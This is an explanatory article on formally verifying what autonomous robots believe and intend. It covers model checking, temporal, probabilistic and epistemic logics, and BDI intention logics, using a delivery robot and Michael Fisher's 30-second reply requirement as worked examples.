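# Verifying what an autonomous system believes and intends: logics that combine belief, intention, probability and time

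## Formal verification, modal logic and agents with explicit beliefs

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when, such as a driverless car, an unmanned aircraft or a search-and-rescue robot. People who check ordinary software ask what it does and when. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that people who check software that makes its own decisions must often also ask why it chose one course of action over another. A robot that drives into a hole its sensors missed has a different fault from one that had the hole on its map and drove in anyway. Stating that difference as a requirement takes a logic with symbols for belief and intention as well as the more familiar ones for time and probability, and proving that a robot meets the requirement takes an algorithm that can handle all four together.

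The tools are easiest to understand through a simple example, such as a delivery robot that carries a parcel from a dock, along a corridor, to an office. A glass door halfway down the corridor is sometimes shut.

### Model checking

Formal verification means showing mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a precisely stated requirement. From the 1960s, researchers did this mainly by writing proofs by hand. This worked for small programs but, according to *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), became too hard for large ones. In the early 1980s, Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France proposed model checking, in which a computer searches the states and runs of a model to see whether a logical formula holds.

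The model is a graph. Each node is a state the system can be in and carries labels for the facts true there. Arrows lead from each state to the states that can come next. The delivery robot needs four states:

| State | Facts true there | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | dock | Corridor |
| Corridor | corridor | Office, Blocked |
| Blocked | corridor, shut | Blocked, Corridor |
| Office | goal | Office |

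A run is an endless sequence of states that follows the arrows from the starting state, here Dock. In one run the door is open, and the robot goes from Dock to Corridor to Office and stays there. In another, the robot finds the door shut, waits a few steps and then gets through.

Temporal logic expresses requirements on runs. "Always p", written G p or □p, is true of a run if p holds in every state of it. "Eventually p", written F p or ◊p, is true if p holds in at least one state. "p until q", written p U q, is true if q holds at some point and p holds at every point before that. For the delivery robot, G ¬(shut ∧ goal) is true of every run, because no state carries both labels (¬ is "not", ∧ is "and"). The formula dock U corridor is also true of every run. But F goal is not, and the model checker returns a run that violates it, called a counterexample: Dock, Corridor, Blocked, Blocked, and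 so on for ever. Clarke, in his part of the lecture, reports that some people use model checking only for its counterexamples, since these help a designer find the problem. Here the problem is a gap in the model, which contains nobody who will open the door and no other route.

These formulas belong to LTL, the temporal logic of single runs. A second family, CTL, describes branching futures by adding A ("along all futures") and E ("along some future"). At Dock, AF goal (arrival is inevitable) is false, but EF goal (arrival is possible) is true. Unlike LTL, CTL can also express AG EF goal, which means that wherever the robot has got to, it can still reach the office.

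There are infinitely many runs, so a CTL checker works on the states. Clarke and Lerda (2007), in *Model Checking*, describe the procedure as labelling. To find where EF goal is true, the checker marks Office, then marks every state with an arrow into a marked state, and repeats until nothing changes. It marks Corridor in the first round and Dock and Blocked in the second, so EF goal is true in every state. For AF goal, the checker again starts with Office, but it marks another state only if all that state's arrows lead to marked states. Corridor has an arrow to Blocked, which is unmarked, so the process stops with only Office marked.

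The work grows in proportion to the size of the graph and the length of the formula. For LTL it grows exponentially with the length of the formula, which is usually acceptable because formulas are short. The size of the graph is a bigger problem. Ten copies of this robot running side by side can have 4¹⁰ joint states, just over a million, which is about as many as a checker can handle by listing states one at a time, according to Clarke and colleagues. Researchers call this growth in the number of states the state explosion problem, and they reduce it by leaving inessential detail out of the model or by storing whole sets of states in compact form.

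### Belief and intention as arrows between states

"Always" and "eventually" are modal operators, symbols put before a statement to mark how it holds. Belief can also be written as a modal operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) credits the idea to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book interpreted knowledge and belief through possible worlds. In this interpretation, an agent that lacks information cannot tell which of several situations it is in, and it believes whatever is true in all of them.

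We can apply this to the robot by adding a second set of arrows to the graph. A belief arrow from one state to another means that the second is compatible with what the robot believes when it is in the first. Logicians call such a set of arrows an accessibility relation, and a set of labelled states with one or more of these relations a Kripke structure. The four-state graph was already a Kripke structure, with the passage of time as its only relation. The formula B p, "the agent believes that p", is true at a state if p is true at every state its belief arrows lead to.

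If the camera cannot detect glass, the robot has the same information in Corridor as in Blocked, so belief arrows lead from each of these states to both of them. B corridor is true at Blocked, but B shut and B ¬shut are both false there because the robot has no belief about whether the door is shut. If the programmer also told the robot to treat any door it cannot see as open, all belief arrows from Corridor and Blocked lead only to Corridor. The robot then wrongly believes at Blocked that the door is not shut.

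Restrictions on the arrows correspond to axioms about belief. The usual package is KD45, named after its four axioms:

- K: if the robot believes p, and believes that p implies q, then it believes q. Every Kripke structure has this property.
- D: the robot never believes both p and ¬p. At least one belief arrow must leave every state.
- 4: if the robot believes p, it believes that it believes p. Wherever two arrows in succession lead, a single arrow must lead too.
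- 5: if the robot does not believe p, it believes that it does not. Any two states that arrows reach from the same place must have arrows to each other.

KD45 leaves out the axiom that whatever the robot believes is true. With that axiom, the operator would describe knowledge, and the model could not represent the robot's mistake about the door. Axiom K and the necessitation rule together imply that the robot believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs, which is more than any real processor could work out.

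A third set of arrows leads from each state to the states compatible with what the agent intends there. I p, "the agent intends that p", is true at a state if p holds at every state its intention arrows reach. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) uses KD45 for belief but only K and D for intention. The robot's intentions must therefore be consistent with one another and closed under implication, but the robot need not intend to have them. (The paper's arrows link whole branching histories rather than single states as here.) Suppose every intention arrow leads to Office. Then I goal is true in all four states, including at every moment of the run in which the door never opens and the robot never arrives.

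When a single language combines the operators, their order matters. F B goal means that at some point the robot will believe it has arrived. B F goal means that the robot believes now that it will arrive at some point. A robot stuck behind the door can satisfy B F goal, because it still expects to arrive, without ever satisfying F B goal.

### Probability and deadlines

AF goal fails because of runs in which the door gets in the way for ever. A designer may care less about whether such runs exist than about how likely they are. A Markov chain is a model whose next state is drawn from fixed probabilities. Let the robot go from Corridor to Office with probability 0.6 and to Blocked with probability 0.4, and let the door open with probability 0.5 at each step that the robot waits. (The figures 0.6 and 0.4 come from Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*,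 where a robot on a six-square grid moves east or fails to.)

Hansson and Jonsson, in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, introduced the logic now known as PCTL for stating requirements on Markov chains. In their example, a service must follow a request within 2 seconds with at least a 98% probability. The PCTL formula P≥p[F≤k goal] means that, with probability at least p, the system reaches the goal within k steps.

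To check P≥0.8[F≤5 goal] at Dock, the computer works backwards from the deadline. With no steps left, the chance of success is 1 at Office and 0 elsewhere. With k steps left, the chance at any state is the average of its successors' chances with k − 1 steps left, weighted by the probability of moving to each. At Corridor with three steps left, for instance, the chance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

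| Steps left | Dock | Corridor | Blocked | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.585 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.834 | 0.683 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.834 | 0.873 | 0.758 | 1 |

The requirement narrowly fails at Dock, where the probability of arriving in time is 0.78. One more step would be enough to meet it. Without a deadline, the robot arrives with probability 1, but AF goal is still false because some runs never arrive, even though their total probability is zero.

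A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choices that have no assigned probabilities. For example, the robot at Blocked could either wait as before or try a side passage, which takes it to the office with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves it where it was. A strategy is a rule for making such choices. The robot's chance of arriving within five steps is still 0.78 if it always waits, but about 0.91 if it always tries the passage. On an MDP, P≥0.8[F≤5 goal] is true only if every strategy meets the bound, so it is false here because always waiting does not. A designer can also have the computer find a strategy that meets the bound. For formulas this simple, the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the MDP.

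Several mature tools do these calculations. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, name PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset, and cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used Markov chains of more than ten billion states. They also report a shift, especially in robotics, from checking a finished design towards generating strategies from the requirement. In all of this work, P measures how often something happens in the model. PCTL has no symbol for how strongly the robot itself believes that it will happen.

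A timed automaton measures elapsed time rather than counting steps. It is a state machine with clocks, which are variables that all advance at the same rate. Conditions on the clocks limit how long the system may stay in a state and when it may leave, and a move can reset a clock to zero. Norman, Parker and Sproston combine clocks with probabilities in *Model Checking for Probabilistic Timed Automata*. Their example is a small protocol that could serve for the robot's radio request to open the door. The sender transmits after 1 to 2 time units, and the message arrives with probability 0.9. If the message is lost, the sender starts again when its clock reads 8. It can give up only once 20 units have passed in total. By then it has made three attempts, so it fails with probability at most 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Because clocks take real values, even this small automaton has infinitely many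 states. Clarke and Lerda describe the standard solution, which is to map the timed automaton onto a finite one that an ordinary search can cover. UPPAAL is a widely used tool for timed automata.

### Agents programmed with beliefs and intentions

In the examples so far a designer drew the belief arrows by hand. A BDI agent (for belief, desire, intention) has its beliefs and intentions written into its program as data, where a verifier can look them up. Its belief base is a list of facts it currently takes to be true. Its goals, or desires, are what it is meant to bring about. Its plans are recipes that a programmer wrote in advance, and its intentions are the goals or plans it is now pursuing, each stored as a stack of steps still to do. In the notation of Fisher and colleagues, a plan for the delivery robot could look like this:

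```
Goal(deliver) : Belief(has_parcel), Belief(not door_shut)
    <- Goal(at_office),
       Action(release_parcel),
       +Belief(delivered).
```

In words, if the robot has the goal of delivering the parcel, and believes that it has the parcel and that the door is not shut, it takes on the goal of being at the office. Once there, it releases the parcel and then adds to its beliefs that it has delivered it.

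The agent runs plans like this one in a loop called the reasoning cycle. In Rao and Georgeff's version, each turn starts with a queue of events, such as a new request or sensor report. The agent lists the options these events open up, selects some and adds them to its intentions. It carries out one elementary action if an intention calls for it. Then it collects new events and drops the goals and intentions it has achieved or now finds impossible. If a bumper touches the glass while the robot is on its way, the sensor report joins the queue, "door_shut" enters the belief base, and on the next turn a plan for shut doors becomes an option.

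Rao and Georgeff reject running the agent by having it prove theorems in its own logic, because a proof can take unlimited time and a robot has to act. Their practical systems store only plain facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if … then". This affects verification, because in the requirement language of Fisher and colleagues, B p is true when p is in the agent's belief base, and I p is true when p is a goal with a stack of steps attached. A robot whose base contains "door_shut" does not thereby believe that it will be late, even if that follows from the door being shut. The symbol B is the same as in the Kripke structure, but here axioms like K hold for it only as far as the program makes them hold.

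The agent is the top layer of the robot. The bottom layer is the hardware, including motors and sensors, and the middle layer consists of continuous controllers, such as an aircraft's autopilot, that steer and keep the speed steady. The agent chooses the destination, passes it to the controllers, and intervenes only when something unexpected happens or a new decision is due. It rarely works with raw sensor values. Instead, a controller sends it an on/off alert when a reading crosses a threshold. The agent's state space is therefore discrete, which suits model checking. Engineers still analyse the controllers with mathematics and simulation, and test the hardware in the field.

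Separating the layers also changes what is proved. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) replace the requirement □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad, "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening". They can check the second without a model of the outside world, by feeding the agent every possible combination of incoming reports. The guarantee covers the agent's decisions but leaves their effects to other kinds of analysis, so a robot that wrongly believes a glass door is open can pass.

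### Checking one model, or asking whether any model exists

Given the Markov chain above, a model checker finds P≥0.8[F≤5 goal] false at Dock. The same formula is satisfiable, which means that it is true in at least one model. If the door is removed, for example, the robot is certain to reach the office in two steps. The formula I goal ∧ I ¬goal is unsatisfiable in structures that obey axiom D, because it is false in all of them. A designer can use a satisfiability test to check whether a list of requirements contradicts itself before anyone has built a model. Satisfiability also underlies general proofs, since a formula holds in all models exactly when its negation holds in none. Clarke and colleagues recall that logicians of the early 1980s cared about satisfiability, and that model checking at first met with confusion because it addressed a different question.

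Model checking and satisfiability testing can differ enormously in difficulty, and each new operator tends to widen the gap. A model checker works on a given finite structure. To evaluate B F goal, it first marks the states where F goal is true and then follows the belief arrows, so adding an operator often adds one more kind of arrow to follow. A satisfiability test has to consider all possible structures, of any size. When belief and time constrain each other, as when the robot must never forget what it has learned, that search can require far more computation. For some combined logics the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Engineers may then be able to check a particular robot against two requirements but have no general method for finding out whether such requirements conflict.

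## A robot that must intend to reply within 30 seconds

A single sentence can state a requirement that combines belief, intention, probability and time. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool and first author of *Verifying autonomous systems*, gave an example in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, published the interview on 9 May 2014.

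Fisher's first version of the requirement concerns only the robot's behaviour. When someone asks the robot for something, the probability that it replies within 30 seconds must be at least 80%. The second version concerns the robot's beliefs and intentions. When someone asks, the probability must be at least 80% that the robot believes it has received the request and then intends to reply within 30 seconds.

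Engineers could already check the behavioural version. Norman and colleagues mention a similar quantity, the probability that an airbag fails to deploy within 0.02 seconds. The version with belief and intention combines logics of probability, real time, intention and belief, and Fisher told Muehlhauser that such combinations had "not yet been studied in great detail". At that point the Liverpool group could verify either an agent's beliefs and intentions or its probabilities, and was working on verifying both together. *Combined model checking for temporal, probabilistic, and real-time logics* (Konur, Fisher and Schewe, 2013) had already described how to build a checker for mixed requirements from existing checkers.

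### Why a prompt reply is not enough

In the notation used for the delivery robot, with one step per second, the behavioural version is:

AG(asked → P≥0.8[F≤30 reply])

That is, whenever someone asks, in any run, the probability of a reply within the next 30 steps is at least 0.8. A robot with no microphone that plays the recording "One moment, please" every 20 seconds meets this behavioural version with probability 1, because nobody ever waits more than 20 seconds. But the robot never believes that anyone has asked and never intends to answer, so the probability in Fisher's other version is 0.

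A designer could strengthen the behavioural requirement so that the robot may speak only when a request is outstanding. This rules out the recording, but if requests are the only sounds in the model, it still allows a robot that says "One moment, please" after any sound. In a real kitchen, that robot also replies when the kettle makes a noise. The designer can add kettles to the model, then doorbells, then televisions, and each addition rules out one more robot that replies for the wrong reason. A requirement on belief and intention excludes all of these robots from the start, because none of them has registered a request. Dennis and Fisher note in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous system's reasons for a choice are often not apparent to an outside observer. A verifier who can inspect the program's belief base is better able to identify them.

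A robot can also intend to reply in time and fail to do so. Suppose that its microphone catches 90% of requests, that the agent always takes no more than a couple of seconds to form the intention to reply to a request it has caught, and that the loudspeaker works 85% of the time. The probability of a timely intention is 0.9, but the probability of a timely reply is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. This robot meets the requirement on intention but not the one on behaviour, while the robot with the recording does the opposite. A specification has to include both requirements to ensure prompt replies given for the right reason.

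### What each operator contributes

One way to write the version with belief and intention is:

AG(asked → P≥0.8[(¬I reply) U≤30 (B requested ∧ I reply)])

Here "requested" is a fact that becomes true when someone asks and stays true. The part in square brackets is true of a run if the robot comes to intend a reply within 30 steps and, at the moment when it first does so, already believes that someone has made a request. Every piece of the formula excludes some robot that the designer would not want:

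| Part of the requirement | Operator | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| When asked | AG(asked → …) | A robot passes if it handles a request at start-up and ignores all later ones |
| Believes it has received the request | B | A robot passes if it intends to reply whenever a timer rings |
| And then | U instead of F | A robot passes if it intends to reply first and learns of the request afterwards |
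| Intends to reply | I | A robot passes if it registers the request and does nothing about it |
| Within 30 seconds | ≤30 | A robot passes if it forms the intention the next day |
| With probability at least 80% | P≥0.8 | With A in its place, one possible failure is enough to reject a robot; with E, one possible success is enough to accept it |

None of these operators expresses causation. A robot could register the request at second 3 and then form the intention at second 5 only because its timer rang, and the formula would still be true of that run. A designer can detect this fault by also requiring AG(I reply → B requested), which fails in any run where the timer rings and nobody has asked. In a BDI agent, a more direct method is to check whether the belief is among the conditions of the plan that produced the intention.

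### Two places for the deadline

In Fisher's sentence, "within 30 seconds" can go with "intending" or with "reply". The formula above attaches it to the intending, so the robot must form its intention by second 30 but may intend to reply at any time. The alternative is to put the deadline inside what the robot intends:

AG(asked → P≥0.8[F (B requested ∧ I P≥1[F≤30 reply])])

The inner P≥1 is needed because PCTL allows "within k steps" only directly inside a probability operator. Konur, Fisher and Schewe keep this rule when they add knowledge operators to PCTL in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems via Combined Model Checking*. An intention with a deadline therefore needs its own probability bound, which a designer may prefer to set at 0.85 instead of 1 if the robot's loudspeaker sometimes fails.

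Different robots satisfy the two formulas. Suppose someone asks a question at noon. Twelve seconds later, one robot forms an intention to reply, but the intention sets no deadline and the robot replies days later. It satisfies the formula in which the deadline applies to forming the intention. Another robot does nothing until one o'clock and then intends to reply within 30 seconds, which satisfies the formula in which the deadline is part of the intention.

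Putting the deadline inside the intention also allows a robot to intend at every moment to reply within the next 30 seconds and never reply, because F≤30 counts from whichever moment is being checked. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by writing an intention as a pair (a, t), where a is an action and t is the time at which the agent will do it. This time is fixed, so it does not move later as the robot waits.

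Even intending to act by a fixed time does not guarantee success. The paper opens with a household robot called Bobby, whose first version drops each task as soon as someone gives it another. The manufacturer's update fixes this, but the new version starts every task at the last possible moment. Its owner tells it to have dinner ready at 7 pm, and it knows that the shop closes at 5. An open bridge delays it, and it arrives minutes after closing time. The updated Bobby formed the right intention, including the deadline, hours in advance, so only a requirement about its behaviour would expose the fault.

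van Zee and colleagues also require an agent's intentions to be coherent with its beliefs. Bobby believes that it can buy food and that it can buy cleaning equipment, but it has money for only one of them. It may not intend both, because an agent must believe that it can carry out all its intended actions together. The axioms K and D for intention are weaker, since a robot that intended to answer ten people at length within the same 30 seconds would still obey them. The price of the stronger condition is that the logic has no probabilities, since every action in it has a certain effect.

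Fisher has used deadlines both for what an agent intends to do and for when it must acquire a goal. In a formula from *Model Checking Combined Temporal Logics* (Fisher, Konur and Schewe, 2009), an agent that expects an attack intends to strike within five seconds, so the deadline is part of what it intends. In a hospital example from *Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher, 2015), a helper robot must, within two minutes, acquire the goal of assisting a patient in danger, but the example sets no deadline for the assistance itself.

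A careful designer would set two deadlines, such as 5 seconds to form the intention and 25 more for the reply, but these are hard to check together. When Konur and colleagues combine knowledge operators with real-time clocks, they allow a deadline outside the knowledge operator or inside it, but not both. This is because the method for nested operators requires an answer for every state, and a checker for timed automata reports only whether a formula holds at the start. In the requirement language of Dennis and colleagues, B and I apply only to single facts, so no deadline fits inside them. A programmer could define a fact named "reply_within_30", but the checker would treat it as a label with no connection to any clock.

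### Two meanings of 80%

In all the formulas so far, the 80% is a frequency. If people make a thousand requests, the robot should form an intention to reply to at least about 800 of them. The wording in the interview supports this reading, because the probability there covers both believing and intending.

Elsewhere Fisher attaches the probability to the belief. In the 2009 formula, the agent believes "with over 75% probability" that the other agent will at some point want to attack. In the hospital example, a controller believes with 95% probability that the helper will have the goal in time. The equivalent for the 30-second requirement is B≥0.8 requested, which means that the robot is at least 80% sure that someone has made a request.

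*Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* has a definition that fits this reading. It assigns probabilities to the worlds that the agent's beliefs leave open and adds up the probabilities of those where the statement is true. Suppose the robot has heard a mumble, and its belief arrows lead to five equally likely worlds. If someone has made a request in four of them, B≥0.8 requested is true, but plain B requested is false because someone would have to have made a request in all five.

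How sure an agent is and how often it is right can come apart completely. The hospital controller may be 95% sure that the helper will respond although someone has taken out the helper's battery, so that the real chance is zero. It may also have no information about a helper that responds every time. A designer may therefore want both numbers in one requirement:

AG(asked → P≥0.8[(¬I reply) U≤30 (B≥0.8 requested ∧ I reply)])

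The outer 0.8 is a property of the robot in its surroundings that engineers estimate by testing, while the inner 0.8 is a threshold that the designer chooses. If the designer lowers the threshold, the robot will act on more of the requests it half hears, but also on more noises that it mistakes for requests, such as a kettle's.

The choice of reading affects whether an algorithm can check the requirement. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (2015) proves that even model checking is undecidable for some of the richer combinations of probability, knowledge and time. It also notes that researchers have paid less attention to model checking an agent's own probabilities over time than to logics like PCTL.

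### Checking choices instead of outcomes

Fisher, Dennis and Webster give a practical reason in *Verifying autonomous systems* for verifying an agent's intentions, even though its actions are what help or hurt people. No model of the real world is exact, so nobody can say for certain what an action will lead to. The agent's choices, however, come from a program that a checker can explore exhaustively. Dennis and colleagues add that a proof about the whole system depends on assumptions hidden in the model, where users and sometimes even the modellers may not notice them. If engineers verify the choices separately, they can write each assumption about the world as an explicit premise.

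The 2013 article also compares the agent with a person. We regard people as acting safely if they consider all the information they have and competently choose the safest option they can see. Aircraft certifiers generally assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and they don't examine the pilot's motives further. With a programmed agent, examiners can check whether it tries to act safely instead of assuming that it does.

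The comparison leads to a distinction between accidental and deliberate harm. If a delivery robot hits a glass door that its camera cannot detect, its beliefs were inaccurate, and the article calls such an agent "innocent". If "door_shut" was in its belief base and it drove on, the agent chose the collision. The authors regard this as possibly the more serious case, since few safeguards would protect people from a robot that causes danger knowingly. They express the rule against it as:

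B(φ → F bad) → ¬I φ

Under this rule, the agent does not intend φ if it believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad. The group's own checker cannot accept the formula as written, because its belief operator B applies only to single facts. A programmer has to supply a belief such as "unsafe" and make sure that the agent acquires it when it should. An agent with no intentions also satisfies the rule. A requirement like the 30-second one rules out such an agent because it obliges the robot to form an intention, and some of the properties the group has verified for aircraft and satellites also rule it out.

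A well-meaning robot can still injure someone if its beliefs are wrong. Suppose a designer requires only that whenever the robot believes it has received a request, it comes to intend a reply within 30 seconds. A robot with a broken microphone meets this requirement, because it never believes it has received a request. Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013), in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, quantify the problem for an unmanned aircraft whose radar is 90% reliable. The agent takes evasive action whenever it believes a collision threatens, so its decisions are sound. But when a collision does threaten, it takes evasive action with a probability of only 90%.

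The three authors accept the point and answer that there are two things to analyse: whether the agent chooses correctly given what it believes, and how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Their article deals with the agent's choices. They write that analysing the accuracy of beliefs may involve continuous and uncertain quantities and so need more complex techniques.

Engineers can combine the two analyses to check Fisher's requirement. The requirement applies when the robot is asked, whether or not it believes it has been asked, so the robot with the broken microphone fails. To prove that another robot passes, engineers can test how often a request enters its belief base within, say, 5 seconds. A model checker can then establish that an agent with this belief always forms the intention to reply within another 25 seconds. If the request enters the belief base in time with a probability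 of at least 0.8, the robot meets the version of the requirement in which the deadline applies to forming the intention.

This is a good answer to the objection that verifying choices ignores beliefs, but it leaves most of the uncertainty in the part that the model checker does not cover. The figure for the microphone comes from tests in particular rooms with particular voices, and no set of tests covers every room. The word "requested" in the belief base is only a label. If the program adds it after every sound, the robot that answers kettles passes both the check on its choices and a test that uses only real requests. Testers would have to measure how often the robot believes there was a request when there was none, as well as how often it misses a real one.

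Some cases are neither clearly accidental nor clearly intentional. A robot that never switches on its camera will not come to believe that a person is in its way, so it can drive on without breaking the rule against knowingly causing harm. We would call a human driver reckless for doing the equivalent. The robot's behavior seems to violate the standard of using all available information, but the formula does not express that standard. To express it, a designer would need to add a requirement that the robot look before it moves.

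Likelihood causes a similar problem. An agent that thinks an action has a one in ten chance of hurting someone does not believe that it will cause harm, so the rule permits the action even if a harmless alternative is available. Fisher, Dennis and Webster name uncertainty and probability as the main extension of their work. They would like to verify that an agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options, and to take into account how bad each outcome would be. This would require the agent itself to hold beliefs that come in degrees.

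## The first logic of belief, desire, intention and time

Under Fisher's requirement, intending to reply is more than believing that someone has asked and wanting to answer. The philosopher Michael Bratman defended this view of human intention in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. As Meyer, Broersen and Herzig explain in *BDI Logics* (2015), Bratman held that a desire may influence what a person does, while an intention controls it. For example, someone who intends to give a lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow cancels other plans and packs a laptop, but someone who would merely like to give it need not do either.

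Bratman's explanation is that people have too little time to work out the best course of action at every moment. Once the lecturer has decided to drive, train timetables no longer matter, and the next problem is where to park. Bratman concluded that no combination of beliefs and desires amounts to an intention.

### Intention as a lasting goal

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, nevertheless built intention out of simpler parts: belief, preference, action and time. Each of their possible worlds is a single timeline. With Pref φ for "the agent prefers that φ", their definitions run as follows, in the slightly simplified form that Meyer and colleagues give:

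```
AGoal φ   =  Pref F φ ∧ B ¬φ
PGoal φ   =  AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (B φ ∨ B G ¬φ))
Intend φ  =  PGoal φ ∧ B F (the agent does something, and then φ)
```

The delivery robot has an achievement goal (AGoal) of being at the office if it prefers to get there eventually and believes it is not there yet. The goal is persistent (PGoal) if the robot keeps it until it believes either that it has arrived or that it never will. A persistent goal is an intention if the robot also believes that its own action will bring it there.

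The definition of a persistent goal refers to the future. This is awkward for a verifier, because whether the robot intends something at noon depends on what happens to its goals afterwards. If a software fault erases the goal at one o'clock, the robot did not have the intention at noon either. Cohen and Levesque's full definition also lets an agent drop a goal for other reasons. For example, a student locked out of a dormitory plans to climb the wall, but gives up the plan when someone else opens the door.

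Later authors both weakened and strengthened the definition. Sadek and Bretier thought it too strict for agents that cooperate, since a robot may achieve its goal by getting a porter to act. They also discussed a stronger version, in which the agent must be willing to use any means it believes would work. Critics replied that this could commit a traveller to stealing a car during a train strike. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites a standard textbook on multi-agent systems that called the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell", and describes the problem as still open.

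### Worlds that branch

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, followed Bratman more closely and gave intention its own operator, with the same status as those for belief and goals. Goals in their logic are desires that are consistent with each other and that the agent believes it can achieve.

They also made each possible world a tree, with one past and a branching future. Branches within a world represent what the agent could choose to do, and separate worlds represent what it does not know. For example, converting a decision tree to this form would turn the outcomes of chance events into separate worlds and keep the agent's choices as branches within each world. Three accessibility relations, one each for beliefs, goals and intentions, link a world at a given moment to the worlds compatible with that attitude.

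Suppose that the delivery robot is at the dock and does not know whether the glass door is open. It can take the corridor, go round by the yard, or stay where it is for ever. The relations lead to these six trees:

| | If the door is open | If the door is shut |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Corridor to office; yard to office; stay at dock | Corridor to shut door; yard to office; stay at dock |
| Goal | Corridor to office; yard to office | Yard to office |
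| Intention | Yard to office | Yard to office |

The goal trees are the belief trees without the branches that never reach the office. The intention trees keep only the route that the robot has chosen.

Let "office" mean that the robot is at the office. To evaluate B EF office, we follow the belief relation to both trees in the first row and look in each for a branch that reaches the office. The yard route provides one in both, so the formula is true. B AF office is false, because each tree also has a branch on which the robot stays at the dock. I AF office is true, because in both intention trees the only branch leads to the office. The robot therefore intends to arrive without believing that it is bound to. (Rao and Georgeff write "optional" for E and "inevitable" for A.)

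The robot also intends to go by the yard, because both intention trees begin with that action. If one tree began with the corridor and the other with the yard, the robot would still intend to arrive but would not intend any particular first step. Rao and Georgeff note that an agent in this position cannot act intentionally until it deliberates and picks an action.

All three relations can change from one moment to the next. If the robot takes the corridor and bumps into the glass, the tree with the open door is no longer compatible with its beliefs.

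### Axioms that link the attitudes

Besides the axioms for each separate attitude, Rao and Georgeff propose axioms that connect the attitudes. In these, e is an elementary action, "does(e)" means that e happens next, successfully or not, and α is a formula about what is possible, such as EF office.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Goal α → B α | The agent believes that its goals are possible |
| I α → Goal α | It intends only what is among its goals |
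| I does(e) → does(e) | It tries to do what it intends to do next |
| I φ → B I φ; Goal φ → B Goal φ | It is aware of its intentions and goals |
| I φ → Goal I φ | It has the goal of intending what it intends |
| done(e) → B done(e) | It notices which actions have taken place |
| I φ → AF ¬I φ | It gives up every intention at some point |

The robot in the example has the goal AF office but does not believe AF office. Without the restriction on α, the first axiom would require the robot to believe that its arrival was inevitable.

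Meyer and colleagues find the third axiom too strict because an agent might reasonably postpone what it intends. The objection has limited force, since "does(e)" refers only to the next step. A robot that wants to let someone finish speaking can intend AF done(reply) and stay silent for now.

The first axiom is one of several proposals, known as forms of realism, for how goals should fit beliefs:

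| Form | Condition on the worlds | Resulting axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | Every goal world is also a belief world | B φ → Goal φ |
| Weak realism (Sadek) | At least one goal world is also a belief world | B φ → ¬Goal ¬φ |
| Strong realism (Rao and Georgeff) | Every belief world has a pruned copy among the goal worlds | Goal α → B α |

Under Cohen and Levesque's condition, anyone who believes that the sun will rise tomorrow has its rising as a goal. Rao and Georgeff wanted to avoid this. Their condition lets an agent regard something as inevitable without adopting it as a goal. (Meyer and colleagues use the name "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's condition, so the terms need care.)

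### Three ways to keep an intention

None of these axioms prevents a robot from dropping an intention a moment after forming it. Rao and Georgeff treat how long an intention persists as a separate choice and describe three strategies. Their "until", written W here, is weaker than U because p W q is also true if p holds forever and q never does.

- Blind commitment: I AF φ → A[I AF φ W B φ]
- Single-minded commitment: I AF φ → A[I AF φ W (B φ ∨ ¬B EF φ)]
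- Open-minded commitment: I AF φ → A[I AF φ W (B φ ∨ ¬Goal EF φ)]

A blindly committed robot keeps its intention to reach the office until it believes it is there. If it learns that a caretaker has locked the building for good, it carries on. A single-minded robot may stop, because it no longer believes that it can arrive. If the recipient cancels the order, a single-minded robot still delivers the parcel, because it still believes that it can. An open-minded robot may drop the intention once arriving is no longer among its goals.

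Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent that obeys the other axioms will always come to believe it has done what it intended (I AF φ → AF B φ). If its beliefs are also true, it will have succeeded. The proof has two steps. The agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded, and by the last axiom in the table it cannot keep an intention forever. If the robot waits forever behind a shut door, correctly believing that it has not arrived, it breaks one of these two rules, so the theorem does not apply. An engineer would have to show that a real robot obeys both rules, which is as hard as showing that it arrives.

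Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the theorem is less useful than one would like, since it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They also prove that, in a world without surprises, a single-minded agent comes to believe it has succeeded if it does only what it intends and keeps its beliefs about the outcome as it acts.

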